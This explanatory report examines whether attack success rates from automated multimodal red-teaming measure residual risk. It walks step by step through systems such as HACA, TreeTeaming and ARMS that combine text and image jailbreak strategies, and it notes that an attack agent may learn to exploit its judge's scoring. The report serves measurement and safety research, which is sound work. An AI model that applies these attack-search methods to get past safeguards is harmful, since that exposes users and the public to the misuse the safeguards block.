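# Reliability of attack success rates as measures of residual risk in automated red-teaming

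## What an attack success rate is and why it is read as a measure of risk

A multimodal AI model accepts more than one kind of data. Most of the big chat assistants now take images as well as text, so a user can upload a photo of a rash and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for malware or help with fraud. They do this mostly through safety fine-tuning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as training an existing model on additional data to make it safer. Many developers also add filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Any such protective measure is called a safeguard.

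Even after refusal training, a model that turns down a plainly worded request may answer it once someone has rephrased it, put it in a story or moved part of it into a picture. An input designed to get past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. Red-teaming is the deliberate search for jailbreaks and other weaknesses, ideally before an attacker finds them. People used to do this by hand, but software now does much of it. One AI model writes the attacks, the model under test answers, and another AI model grades the answers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation has blurred the line between red-teaming and ordinary benchmarking. Manual red teams mostly delivered descriptions of problems, with examples, while automated red-teaming usually produces a percentage called the attack success rate (ASR).

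### The parts of a test

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, ran a test of this kind at ByteDance with all the usual parts. The *target model* is the model under test, and they tested five, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *request* is one harmful goal in its original wording. They took 350 requests from an existing collection called SafeBench, 50 in each of seven categories such as fraud, hate speech and malware. A *strategy* is a way of recasting a request so that the target model may answer it. They had 30 strategies, half for text and half for images. Some rearrange the layout, some disguise the intent, and some distort the characters or pixels. The software picked six strategies at a time and used other generative models to write the text and draw the image.

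An *attempt* is one query to the target model and the model's one answer. The *attempt budget* is the largest number of attempts the software may make on a request. Zhao and colleagues set it at ten, and the software stopped early if an attempt succeeded. The *judge* determines whether an attempt counts as a success. It can be a person, a simple rule (for instance, that the answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases) or another AI model. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

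The headline result is an average attack success rate (ASR) of 95.48% across the five target models. On GPT-5 the ASR was 97.71%, or 342 of the 350 requests. The same requests in their original wording, without any strategy, succeeded only 27 times (7.71%). Someone who saw only one of these two GPT-5 rates would think the model's safeguards were in good shape or that it barely had any, depending on which rate they saw.

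### The formula

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write down the version of the ASR that most studies use, at least implicitly. Take $n$ requests, and call the $i$-th one $q_i$. The target model's answer on attempt $t$ is $y_{it}$. The judge $J$ looks at the request and the answer and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. With an attempt budget of $K$,

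$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K_i\,\right]$$

where $K_i$ is the number of attempts the software actually spent on request $i$. It can be smaller than $K$, because the search may stop at the first success. The term in square brackets contributes 1 if any attempt on that request succeeded and 0 otherwise. So each request enters the sum once, however many attempts it took. The subscripts are there for a reason: change the judge or the budget and you have a different rate, even with the target model and the requests fixed.

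The denominator is easy to misread. Suppose a test has four requests and the software makes three attempts at each:

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Success on this request? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | refusal | harmful answer | refusal | yes |
| B | harmful answer | refusal | refusal | yes |
| C | refusal | refusal | refusal | no |
| D | refusal | refusal | harmful answer | yes |

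Three of the twelve attempts succeeded, so the rate per attempt is 25%. Three of the four requests had at least one success, so the ASR is 75%. If all three harmful answers had come from request B, the rate per attempt would still be 25%, but the ASR would fall to 25%. So you can't calculate one rate from the other without knowing how the successes were distributed across the requests.

Both figures are correct. The 25% is closer to the experience of someone who tries once and gives up, and the 75% to that of someone who keeps going. But Chouldechova and colleagues call the name "attack success rate" misleading because it sounds like the share of attacks that succeed, when it is the share of attack *goals* that the attacker met. Their own introduction defines it loosely as "the fraction of attacks" before a later section corrects this, which suggests that the loose reading is hard to avoid.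 Because the rate counts goals, a tester can raise an ASR just by allowing more attempts, without improving the attack.

### Why people want one number for remaining risk

The US standards agency NIST defines *residual risk* in its glossary as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. By these definitions, the residual risk of an AI system is roughly the expected harm that remains once its safeguards are in place.

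An ASR can be at most one ingredient of residual risk, because it doesn't account for severity or for how often anyone attacks. People read it as a measure of residual risk because testers run the attacks with the safeguards on, so the attacks that succeed are the ones the safeguards failed to stop. The vocabulary has started to merge too. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, uses "residual" in its title for a test of automated attacks on three Anthropic models. The test used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed.

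People want such a number to help them make decisions, such as whether to release a system. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (a legal category that doesn't include every chatbot) to reduce the residual risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". They must also test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The article doesn't mention attack success rates, but an ASR is an obvious choice for a provider who needs a metric and a probabilistic threshold for misuse.

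Buyers and governments also want to compare models. When NIST evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, the most secure of them responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. It is hard not to conclude from those figures that the DeepSeek model is far more dangerous. Developers also compare the safety of new models with that of their earlier ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, published with the model, reports that in tests of cyber misuse the newer model was much more reliable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at refusing malicious requests, but also more likely to refuse requests it should have fulfilled.

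Engineers also use the ASR to check whether a change has made a system safer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, built protective software around AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a file system or a payment service. Averaged over fifteen pairings of a model with a field of work, the software cut the ASR for direct attacks, in which the user asks for the harmful thing, from 50.9% to 12.6%. For attacks hidden in the material the agent reads, the ASR fell from 40.4% to 7.4%. They also report that the agents' score on legitimate tasks fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. This second measure is necessary because an agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a low ASR alone doesn't distinguish a good safeguard from one that makes the agent useless.

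### What the rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, ask what an ASR is supposed to be a measurement *of*. They borrow their tools from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to put numbers on things nobody can observe directly, such as how democratic a country is. Their answer is that the reported rate is an estimate of an underlying probability, the *attack success probability*, and that this probability has no definite value until someone fixes a *threat model*. In their version a threat model has three components:

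- a success criterion $s$, which settles for any request and answer whether the answer is truly the kind of behaviour the tester cares about;
- a distribution of requests $\mathcal{D}$, meaning the harmful goals that matter and how much weight each gets;
- the attack conditions $\mathcal{C}$, meaning what the attacker knows, has and may do.

One also has to say how the attempts on a request add up to a success. If any success within $K$ attempts is enough, the underlying probability is

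$$\alpha = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(q, y_t) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

where $q$ is a request drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the target model's answers when the attacker works under the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. Compare this with the formula for the ASR. The judge $J$ has given way to the criterion $s$, and the list of $n$ requests has given way to the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Nobody running a test has direct access to $s$ or $\mathcal{D}$. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.1's verdicts and 350 entries from SafeBench. What they (or their readers) would like to know about is $\alpha$, for some reasonable choice of $s$, $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{C}$.

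An ASR can differ from $\alpha$ because of sampling error, but that error is manageable. If 350 requests were drawn at random from $\mathcal{D}$ and the judge never erred, the ASR would fall within about five percentage points of $\alpha$ 95% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about bias, which doesn't shrink as the test gets bigger. Taking fifty requests from each of seven categories is a design decision, and there's no particular reason to expect that mix to match what attackers want. A judge that misclassifies a certain style of answer as harmful will also keep doing so however many requests are tested.

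$\alpha$ itself may also be the wrong thing to estimate. They give the example of a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". This definition is precise and a judge could apply it without error, but the resulting rate would have no bearing on safety. Actual studies are less arbitrary, but they tend to go from a vague word like "safety" to a dataset, a judge and a table of percentages without writing down $s$. Most of them in effect equate safety with refusing, a choice of $s$ that some researchers now dispute.

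### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain when two rates are comparable. Researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one. After three years, 65% of patients on the new treatment and 40% of those on the standard one are alive. Suppose a new jailbreaking method has an ASR of 65% and an older one has an ASR of 40%.

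In both cases, nobody disputes that 65 is more than 40, but this only describes the patients or prompts in the study. A doctor who says that the new treatment keeps patients alive longer is making an inference from the people in the trial to a wider population of patients. Calling the treatment "superior" also assumes that three-year survival is what matters, and sets aside side effects, cost and access. People who say that one model is safer than another because its ASR is lower are describing, generalizing and judging what matters all at once, usually without noticing.

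**Conceptual coherence** requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, its conclusion would be invalid however many patients it enrolled. Chouldechova and colleagues found that such comparisons are common in published red-teaming, for example when one rate allows a single attempt per request and the other takes the best of several hundred. They also found that papers often define their ASR too loosely for a reader to check whether the rates are comparable.

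**Measurement validity** means that each reported rate accurately measures its underlying probability. In the trial, it would fail if the hospital lost track of deaths more often in one group than in the other. In red-teaming, it fails when the requests on the list are a poor sample of the ones that matter, or when the judge makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's.

The comparison is meaningful if both conditions hold. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running exactly the same procedure on every model, as a good deal of work on shared benchmarks tries to do, is neither enough to meet these conditions nor strictly required. The same procedure can measure different things in different settings. If children take an intelligence test in a language only some of them speak, their scores won't be comparable, however uniform the testing. Similarly, a benchmark stops working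 on a new model whose developers unknowingly trained it on the benchmark's contents. A fair test also sometimes has to vary. Measuring toxic speech in Canada, for example, requires different materials for English and French, under one shared definition of toxic speech.

The gap between 94% and 8% in the NIST figures is so wide that a judge would have to be wildly inconsistent between models to produce it alone. Inconsistent judging could more plausibly explain a gap between 45% and 38%. The NIST figures do depend on the attack conditions, since they describe one common technique. A developer who has trained a model against that particular technique will get a low rate on it, but the model may still fall to a different one. It is therefore fair to read a lower rate as greater resistance to this technique, but calling the model safer requires more evidence.

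The conditions also apply when only one model is tested, because Chouldechova and colleagues also count checking a measurement against a fixed value as a comparison. A company that will release a model only if its ASR is below 5% is making such a comparison, so it needs to know what probability the 5% refers to and whether its test measures that probability.

### Red-teaming without a rate

They limit their argument to red-teaming that produces measurements. Much red-teaming only looks for examples of failure, including unanticipated kinds, which they describe as an "existence proof". A single harmful answer shows that the target model can produce one, so for this purpose it doesn't matter whether the requests were representative or how many attempts it took. Judge error also matters less, because a person can read the answer. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a successful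 example demonstrates a vulnerability but leaves open how consistently the attack works across requests and models and how much effort it takes, which are questions that require a rate to answer.

The same test can produce both sorts of finding. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the model blocked every harmful request that arrived in plain form, and that low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time. It also reports that a publicly available jailbreak written for the previous model worked on the new one without any changes. This finding needs no percentage to show that the developer hadn't fixed a known vulnerability, and the developer can start work on it without knowing anything about $\mathcal{D}$.

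A successful attack shows that a system is vulnerable, but a red team that finds nothing has shown only that its own attacks failed within its budget. The next strategy may still work. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Anthropic has described red-teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative evaluations and help in building them.

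## How an automated search over text and image strategies is run

An attack success rate depends on both how well the software searches for attacks and how well the target model resists them. The Hierarchical Atomic Combination Attack (HACA), the ByteDance system that Zhao and colleagues tested, is convenient to analyze because a separate component does each job.

### One request, step by step

Zhao and colleagues drew their strategies from published research on jailbreaks. They had language models extract the core trick from each source and write it up in a standard form, and they kept 30 strategies for their library. Each entry has a name, instructions, an example and two labels. The first label marks the strategy as text or image, and the second gives its layer, which is structural (layout), semantic (intent) or syntactic (characters and pixels).

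Three layers for each of two kinds of input make six slots, with five strategies per slot. The search on a single request then runs like this:

1. A language model called the planner reads the request and the library and picks one strategy for each slot.
2. A second language model writes the text of the attack from the request and the three text strategies.
3. The same model turns the three image strategies into a description of a picture, and the image generator Flux.1-dev draws it.
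4. The software sends the text and the picture to the target model and collects the answer.
5. GPT-4.1, as the judge, reads the original request and the answer and gives a score from 1 to 5. An answer gets a 5 only if it is harmful and fully does what the request asked.
6. A score of 4 or more counts as a success and ends the search. Otherwise the software goes back to step 1, up to a limit of ten attempts.

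The planner follows two rules. The first is that strategies in the same layer should support each other, so if the text claims a professional setting, the picture should show one too. The second is that strategies in different layers should not interfere with each other. For example, rearranging an image should not destroy a relation between objects that the disguise depends on. Five options in each of six slots give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the software tries at most ten of them per request. In a small comparison on GPT-5, picking strategies at random did nearly as well as using the planner.

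The search has a formal objective. Let $q$ be the request, $S_T$ and $S_I$ the chosen text and image strategies, $G_T$ and $G_I$ the text and image generators, $M$ the target model, and $h$ the judge's score from 1 to 5. The software looks for

$$\max_{S_T,\,S_I}\; h\big(q,\; M(X_T, X_I)\big), \qquad X_T = G_T(S_T, q), \quad X_I = G_I(S_I, q)$$

The search aims to find the six strategies whose resulting text and image elicit the answer that the judge scores as most harmful. The yes-or-no verdict $J$ in the ASR formula is 1 whenever $h \ge 4$.

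The planner is a language model following instructions, and each attack is scored only after the target has answered. Zhao and colleagues call this a constrained optimisation, but it isn't one in the mathematical sense. Because the software stops at a score of 4, it may also miss a better attack. It's unclear whether the planner learns from failed attempts, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to guess. The paper describes the planner as "history-aware", but the formula for it has only the request and the library as inputs. If the planner can see earlier failures, the tenth attempt should be better than the first; otherwise, the ten attempts are separate draws from the same procedure.

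### What HACA found

The table gives the ASR (in percent) against each of the five target models on the same 350 requests. InternVL-3.5 and LLaVA-1.6 are small open models, and VLGuard is a LLaVA model with extra safety fine-tuning.

| Method | Kind of attack | InternVL-3.5 | LLaVA-1.6 | VLGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | plain request | 16.00 | 33.43 | 30.00 | 14.57 | 7.71 |
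| FigStep | request written into an image | 31.71 | 83.14 | 7.71 | 20.00 | 5.71 |
| QR-Attack | request paired with a related image | 3.71 | 42.00 | 6.00 | 11.14 | 2.57 |
| SI-Attack | shuffled text and image | 21.43 | 29.14 | 9.14 | 42.29 | 15.71 |
| HADES | harmful images, refined with feedback | 67.14 | 78.57 | 45.71 | 56.57 | 34.43 |
| IDEATOR | text and image invented by an AI model | 81.43 | 90.29 | 61.43 | 74.57 | 64.57 |
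| HACA | six strategies combined | 99.14 | 99.71 | 83.14 | 97.71 | 97.71 |

HACA has the highest attack success rate on every target, averaging 95.48%, compared with about 74% for IDEATOR, the second highest. VLGuard was the most resistant, particularly on hate speech, where HACA succeeded on 64% of requests.

The ranking of the models changes with the attack. With plain requests, GPT-5 looks about four times as resistant as VLGuard (attack success rates of 7.71% and 30%). With IDEATOR, the two are roughly level. With HACA, the success rate against GPT-5 is more than 14 points higher than against VLGuard. A buyer would therefore draw opposite conclusions about which model is safer from the top and bottom rows of the table.

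Part of the reason may be that a disguised attack only works on a model that can see through the disguise. *TreeTeaming*, by Li, Li and Shao, describes an existing attack that makes the target undo a transformation of an image before answering. It succeeded on 97.8% of requests with GPT-4o and on none with the much weaker LLaVA-1.5, which the paper attributes to LLaVA being unable to restore the image. An ASR of zero in that case reflects the model's limited ability. This can't fully explain the VLGuard result, though, because HACA succeeded on 99.71% of requests with LLaVA-1.6, a model of the same size. The safety fine-tuning probably contributed too.

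The gap between HACA and its rivals also has several causes. HACA, IDEATOR, HADES and SI-Attack each had a budget of ten attempts, but Zhao and colleagues don't count FigStep and QR-Attack among the methods that query the target repeatedly. They used GPT-4.1 to write IDEATOR's attacks and a different model to write HACA's. They also list TreeTeaming as a baseline but report no results for it. The table therefore shows that HACA beat the other methods as each was configured, but it is hard to say how much of its 33-point lead over IDEATOR on GPT-5 comes from the design of the search.

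### Other ways to search

HACA chooses from a fixed list, whereas *IDEATOR*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, has a vision-language model (another name for a multimodal model) invent the attacks. This attacker model receives the harmful goal and writes a text for the target and a description of an image, which Stable Diffusion 3 Medium then draws. The attacker then receives the target's answer and the image, writes a short analysis of what went wrong and tries again. The target has no record of earlier attempts.

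In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues ran seven separate lines of attack on each request, with three rounds per line, for up to 21 attempts. The open model MiniGPT-4 served as both attacker and target. The ASR was 94% on 100 requests from the AdvBench collection, though MiniGPT-4 answered 35% of them with no attack. In a rough comparison, refining one line of attack over three rounds reached 68%, and starting three lines with one round each reached 64%. The difference of four requests is too small to favour either approach.

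IDEATOR uses MiniGPT-4 as its attacker because the model is permissive. Models with stronger safety training often refuse to write attacks, and those that agree tend to be less capable. The IDEATOR paper lists this trade-off as a limitation. It also matters when interpreting HACA's results table, where IDEATOR runs with GPT-4.1 instead. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than MiniGPT-4 but has also had safety training, so the change could have made IDEATOR look either better or worse than the original version.

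TreeTeaming searches for the strategies themselves. A language model called the orchestrator starts from a single example and proposes between three and six strategies, grouped under broader categories, which form the first branches of a tree. The software tries each strategy on a random 50 of the requests and records the strategy's ASR and its most common cause of failure. After that, each round does one of two things. It rewrites the most successful strategy that still has rewrites left (each gets two), using the cause of failure as a guide, or it adds a new strategy to the tree. A threshold settles which:

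$$\tau = \max\left\{\,0.4\left(1 - \frac{N}{15}\right),\; 0.1\right\}$$

where $N$ is the number of strategies so far and 15 is the maximum. A strategy is worth rewriting only if its ASR is above $\tau$. With six strategies in the tree the bar stands at 24%, and with twelve it has reached its floor of 10%. Early on, then, the software keeps looking for new ideas unless it already has a good one, and later it makes do with what it has.

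A second component, the actuator, carries out each strategy. It is a language model with 11 image tools for tasks such as rotating, recolouring, combining and generating pictures. It gets up to five tries per sample and is told after each failure whether the target refused outright, evaded the request or gave an answer that wasn't harmful enough. Li and colleagues ran TreeTeaming on 500 SafeBench requests, including three categories of professional advice that the HACA test left out. The average ASR over twelve targets was 89.48%, with 87.6% on GPT-4o and 61.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A full run took 11.75 hours per target.

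They also tested whether attacks and strategies transfer from one target to another. The software's finished attacks on DeepSeek-VL, a weak open model, worked on GPT-4o for only 18.8% of requests. When they kept DeepSeek-VL's strategies but had the actuator make new attacks for GPT-4o, the rate was 81.6%, close to the 87.6% from a complete search. A strong new model may therefore do well on a benchmark of saved attacks even though the strategies behind those attacks still work on it.

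In *ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o agent runs the search, using 17 stored attacks as tools. Each attack is packaged as a separate program so that other researchers can add their own. The agent can run one attack on the output of another, or combine the text from one with the image from another. It has 30 actions per request, and each action can rework the attack or send it to the target.

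ARMS is the only one of these systems that learns from one request to the next as a matter of course. Its memory is a grid with a row for each category of risk and a column for each stored attack, and each cell holds the highest-scoring attack of that type so far. When a new request comes in, the agent either looks up the three most similar entries or ignores the memory and explores. For the $i$-th request, the probability of exploring is

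$$\varepsilon_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-(i-1)}$$

The exploration rate is 100% for the first request, 43% for the second, 22% for the third and about 12% by the fifth, so exploration is nearly over after a handful of requests. The result on any one request therefore depends on which requests came before it, and shuffling the list could change the ASR. The usual margin of error for a percentage also assumes that the requests are independent, which they aren't here.

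ARMS had an attack success rate (ASR) of between 73.8% and 96.0% against Claude 4 Sonnet on six sets of requests, but Chen and colleagues calculate ASR in two ways. For three of the sets, it is the share of requests on which the judge gave the top mark of 5. For the other three, including StrongReject (93.3%), it is the average of the judge's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the second definition, a model that gives a half-harmful answer to every request has the same ASR, 50%, as one that refuses half of the requests and fully complies with the rest.

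In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a common framework for running the many designs in use. It has six replaceable parts: the target model, the requests, the attack, the judge, an evaluator that computes attack success rates and an orchestrator that runs everything in parallel. A settings file specifies which parts to combine. The framework includes 37 attack methods, and they ran it on 20 models. On GPT-5.2, success rates ranged from 0% for the weakest methods to 99% for the strongest, with an average of 22.94%. This average depends mostly on which methods are included, and adding ten weak ones would lower it and make GPT-5.2 look safer.

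Token use varied about as much. The most token-intensive method used 9.44 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for) against GPT-5.2, and the least intensive methods used fewer than 200,000.

| System | What varies | What it optimises | What it remembers | What it may spend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HACA | choice of six strategies from 30 | judge's score on the answer | best attempt on the request; use of failures unclear | 10 attempts per request |
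| IDEATOR | free text and image | no explicit score; attacker's own analysis | earlier answers within one line of attack | 21 attempts per request |
| TreeTeaming | the strategies themselves | each strategy's ASR on 50 requests | tree of strategies, with rates and causes of failure | 15 strategies, 5 tries per sample |
| ARMS | order and mix of 17 stored attacks | judge's score on the answer | best past attacks, across requests | 30 actions per request |
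| OpenRT | any of its six parts | depends on the attack | depends on the attack; full log of each run | depends on the attack |

### The judge inside the search

HACA uses GPT-4.1's verdicts both to end the search on each request and to count the successes in the reported rate. The software therefore stops at the first answer that GPT-4.1 accepts, even a harmless one accepted by mistake, and every further attempt is another chance for such a mistake.

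In ARMS the judge has even more influence, because the agent uses the judge's feedback to revise its attack. Chen and colleagues ran one test against GPT-4o twice, using requests written to violate the EU AI Act. The attack success rate was 76.9% with GPT-4o as the judge and 100% with the reasoning model o3-mini.

GPT-4o and o3-mini were about equally strict when they scored attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the same set of requests. GPT-4o gave the top mark to 76.9% and o3-mini to 78.5%, which counts against the explanation that o3-mini is simply more lenient. Chen and colleagues think o3-mini gives better guidance on complicated legal policies, so the agent ends up with better attacks. That may be right, but the agent may also have found, after up to 30 rounds of o3-mini's feedback, the sort of answer that o3-mini overrates. In either case, o3-mini would give high scores. Having a person,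 or a judge that played no part in the search, score the answers from the 100% run would help to tell the two explanations apart.

The other systems separate the two jobs to some degree. In IDEATOR's original procedure, the attacker does its own analysis, the software runs every round, and people read the answers afterwards, counting a success only if the answer is harmful, relevant and actionable. This is slow, but the search has no automatic judge to exploit. Li and colleagues scored TreeTeaming's results with Llama Guard 3, a model built to classify unsafe content, and then again with GPT-4o-mini. The ASR on GPT-4o was 87.6% with the first judge and 89.8% with the second. So the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one judge, although two AI judges may well share a weakness.

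### Settings that have to be on record

Two of these studies report very different rates for the same attack, HADES. Zhao and colleagues measured an ASR of 34.43% on GPT-5, while in OpenRT the ASR was 1.0% on GPT-5.1 and 0% on GPT-5.2. Perhaps OpenAI fixed the weakness between versions. But the two teams also used different requests, judges and thresholds for success (4 in HACA, 5 in OpenRT), and without knowing these settings a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the test.

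Attack success rates depend on the version of the target model. Under OpenRT's fixed settings, IDEATOR succeeded on 73.0% of requests with GPT-5.1 and 31.5% with GPT-5.2, so a minor update more than halved the rate. Zhao and colleagues give a dated version for GPT-5, from August 2025, but none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A provider can change the model behind an undated name, after which nobody can repeat the test on the same model.

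The service testers use to reach the model also affects the measured success rate. Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's interface blocked one type of attack on Claude 4 Opus and returned an empty answer, which didn't happen with Claude 4 Sonnet. A rate measured through such an interface reflects both the model and the provider's filters. Customers probably want to know this combined rate, but it won't match a test of the model alone.

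Changing the model that writes the attacks can move the attack success rate (ASR) as much as changing the target. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ARMS had an ASR of 95.2% with GPT-4o as the agent and 80.6% with Qwen3-235B. When Li and colleagues replaced only TreeTeaming's actuator, the ASR rose from 76.4% to 89.8% on one target but by just 1.6 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so readers can't apply a fixed correction. ASRs may also gradually rise as attacker models improve, even if the targets don't change.

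The image generator should be treated the same way, since a strategy that relies on legible words in a picture will fail if the generator can't produce them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that HACA depends heavily on its external generators and may do worse with weaker ones. But they name the model that writes the attacks as DeepSeek-V1 while citing the paper on DeepSeek-R1, and they don't name the planner's model.

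A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Few tests report one, although even a short instruction can have a large effect. Li and colleagues tried a defence called AdaShield, a paragraph telling the model to check the image for harmful content before doing anything else. With this defence, TreeTeaming's attack success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87.6% to 75.4%, and the rate for the attack that relies on transformed images fell from 97.8% to 53.6%. Companies that build products on these models nearly always write their own system prompts, so a test without one measures a configuration that few users encounter.

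Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. At a temperature of zero, the target gives much the same answer to the same input, so repeating a failed attack word for word gains little, but at higher temperatures the repeat may succeed. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for the target and the judge and to 0.8 for the agent. Wang and colleagues set it to 1.0 for OpenRT's attackers and to 0 for its judge. Zhao and colleagues report neither a temperature nor a system prompt.

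Li and colleagues handled randomness differently for the fixed attacks that they compared with TreeTeaming. They ran each attack five times and counted a success if any of the five answers was harmful. They describe this as a way to mitigate randomness, but it raises the measured success rate. Averaging the five runs would have mitigated randomness without that increase.

That leaves the stopping rule, which includes the judge's threshold, the budget and the unit in which the budget is counted. Ten attempts in HACA, 30 actions in ARMS and five tries per sample in TreeTeaming aren't on a common scale. If TreeTeaming gives all 15 strategies five tries on a request, the target faces 75 attempts. When Li and colleagues compare their 87.6% on GPT-4o with 82.04% for an older system called Trust-VLM, their own system had five refinements per sample and the older one had 50. (Their appendix attaches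 the two percentages to the wrong systems.)

The rule should also cover attempts that go wrong. TreeTeaming has a checker that rejects samples that don't follow the intended strategy, and switching it on raised the ASR on GPT-4o from 78.8% to 87.6%. The gain could come from better attacks or from excluding unsuccessful samples from the count, and these have different implications for GPT-4o's safety. OpenRT counts an attack that crashes as a failed attack, so a software bug makes the target look safer.

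A settings file like OpenRT's would supply most of the missing details. Zhao and colleagues withheld their complete code and detailed workflow to prevent misuse, which is reasonable for the attacks themselves. But the name of the planner's model, the temperatures and the target's system prompt would be of little use to an attacker, and without them nobody can check the reported 97.71% attack success rate.

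## Choosing the set of harmful requests

Each search in the last section began with a list of harmful requests, usually one that another team had published. The ASR depends partly on what the list contains. Harms that aren't on the list can't affect the ASR. If the list includes a request that breaks no rule, the model's answer to it can still count as a successful attack. And because an ASR is an average over requests, a category with more requests has more influence on it.

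### What the common benchmarks contain

HACA's 350 requests come from SafeBench, a set of 500 questions by Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023), in *FigStep*. They chose ten topics that the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta forbid, had GPT-4 write 50 questions on each, and read the results to check that the questions did violate common policy. Zhao and colleagues kept seven of the topics. (Another benchmark, *SafeBench* (2024), has the same name but 9,200 samples in 23 sub-categories, some of them audio, so it pays to check which one a study used.)

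Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write the 1,680 questions in *MM-SafetyBench*. Each question comes with three alternative images, for a total of 5,040 pairs. As a quality check, they put every question to GPT-4 and removed the ones it answered precisely. This removes some harmless questions, but also the harmful ones on which GPT-4 fails, so the set probably makes GPT-4 and similar models look safer than they are.

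*HarmBench* (2024) has 510 behaviours in four groups: standard, contextual, copyright and multimodal. Its curators chose requests that violate laws or widely held norms and tried to avoid any that could have a legitimate purpose. They counted each underlying behaviour once because they considered rephrasing a request to be part of the attack. Attacks succeed more often on the contextual behaviours than on the standard ones, and much less often on the copyright ones, so a "HarmBench" rate depends on which groups the tester used. *StructTransform* (2025), for example, used only 159 standard behaviours.

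VLJailbreakBench is a list of finished attacks that Wang and colleagues generated with IDEATOR, running on Google's Gemini with its safety settings off. An attack success rate on this benchmark depends on how well the target model resists those particular attacks. Saved attacks can transfer poorly to other models, as TreeTeaming's did from DeepSeek-VL to GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | One entry | Make-up | Origin |
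| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBench | plain question | 10 topics, 50 questions each | GPT-4, with a manual check |
| MM-SafetyBench | question with an image | 13 scenarios, 44 to 167 questions each | GPT-4, minus the questions it answered |
| HarmBench | harmful behaviour, sometimes with context or an image | 510 behaviours in 4 groups | curated to break laws or norms |
| VLJailbreakBench | finished attack in text and image | output of IDEATOR | Gemini with safety settings off |

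The sets overlap despite their different names. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 400 image-question pairs that combines questions from MM-SafetyBench and *FigStep* with new ones from GPT-5.6 Sol. Questions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023 therefore still affect the attack success rates of 2026 models. Two benchmarks may also give similar results because they share questions.

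### Requests that break no rule

Many studies report a baseline, which is the share of requests that succeed in their original wording on the first attempt. If the baseline is high, either the model is unsafe or the requests aren't very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the high baselines in a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues, who had written ten requests for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Without any attack, these 160 requests succeeded 31% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% of the time on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, such as adult content, baselines reached 80 to 94%.

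The wording of the requests explains much of this. One of the adult-content requests is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is for an explanation of how subscriptions to adult websites work. It's hard to see how any provider's policy could reasonably be read to forbid answering them.

Chouldechova and colleagues then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. They found that answering one request would clearly violate the policy, while seven requests were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the requests are phrased as questions about whether the model *can* do something, so a response of "yes" followed by a question about the details of the campaign may count as a jailbreak. In the example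 answers that Chu and colleagues had published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

Chu and colleagues reported ASRs above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as a failure to uphold OpenAI's own ban. But a model could answer nine of the ten requests and still commit only one clear violation. Whether the borderline requests count as violations depends partly on how one reads the policy, which forbade users to "perform or facilitate" these activities. Someone who thinks that generic advice on running a campaign facilitates it could count all seven borderline requests, for a total of eight violations. The ASR doesn't show which reading was used. OpenAI has also changed the policy several times since, so a request that was a violation when it was written may not be one now.

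This is a failure of *content validity*. A test has content validity if its items represent the domain it is supposed to measure. Here the domain is requests that a model shouldn't fulfil, and most of the ten political items aren't clearly in it. A better judge wouldn't help much, because correctly detecting that the model answered a question doesn't establish that answering it was a violation. A test can also lack content validity by leaving out part of the domain, which is harder to notice because no item looks out of place.

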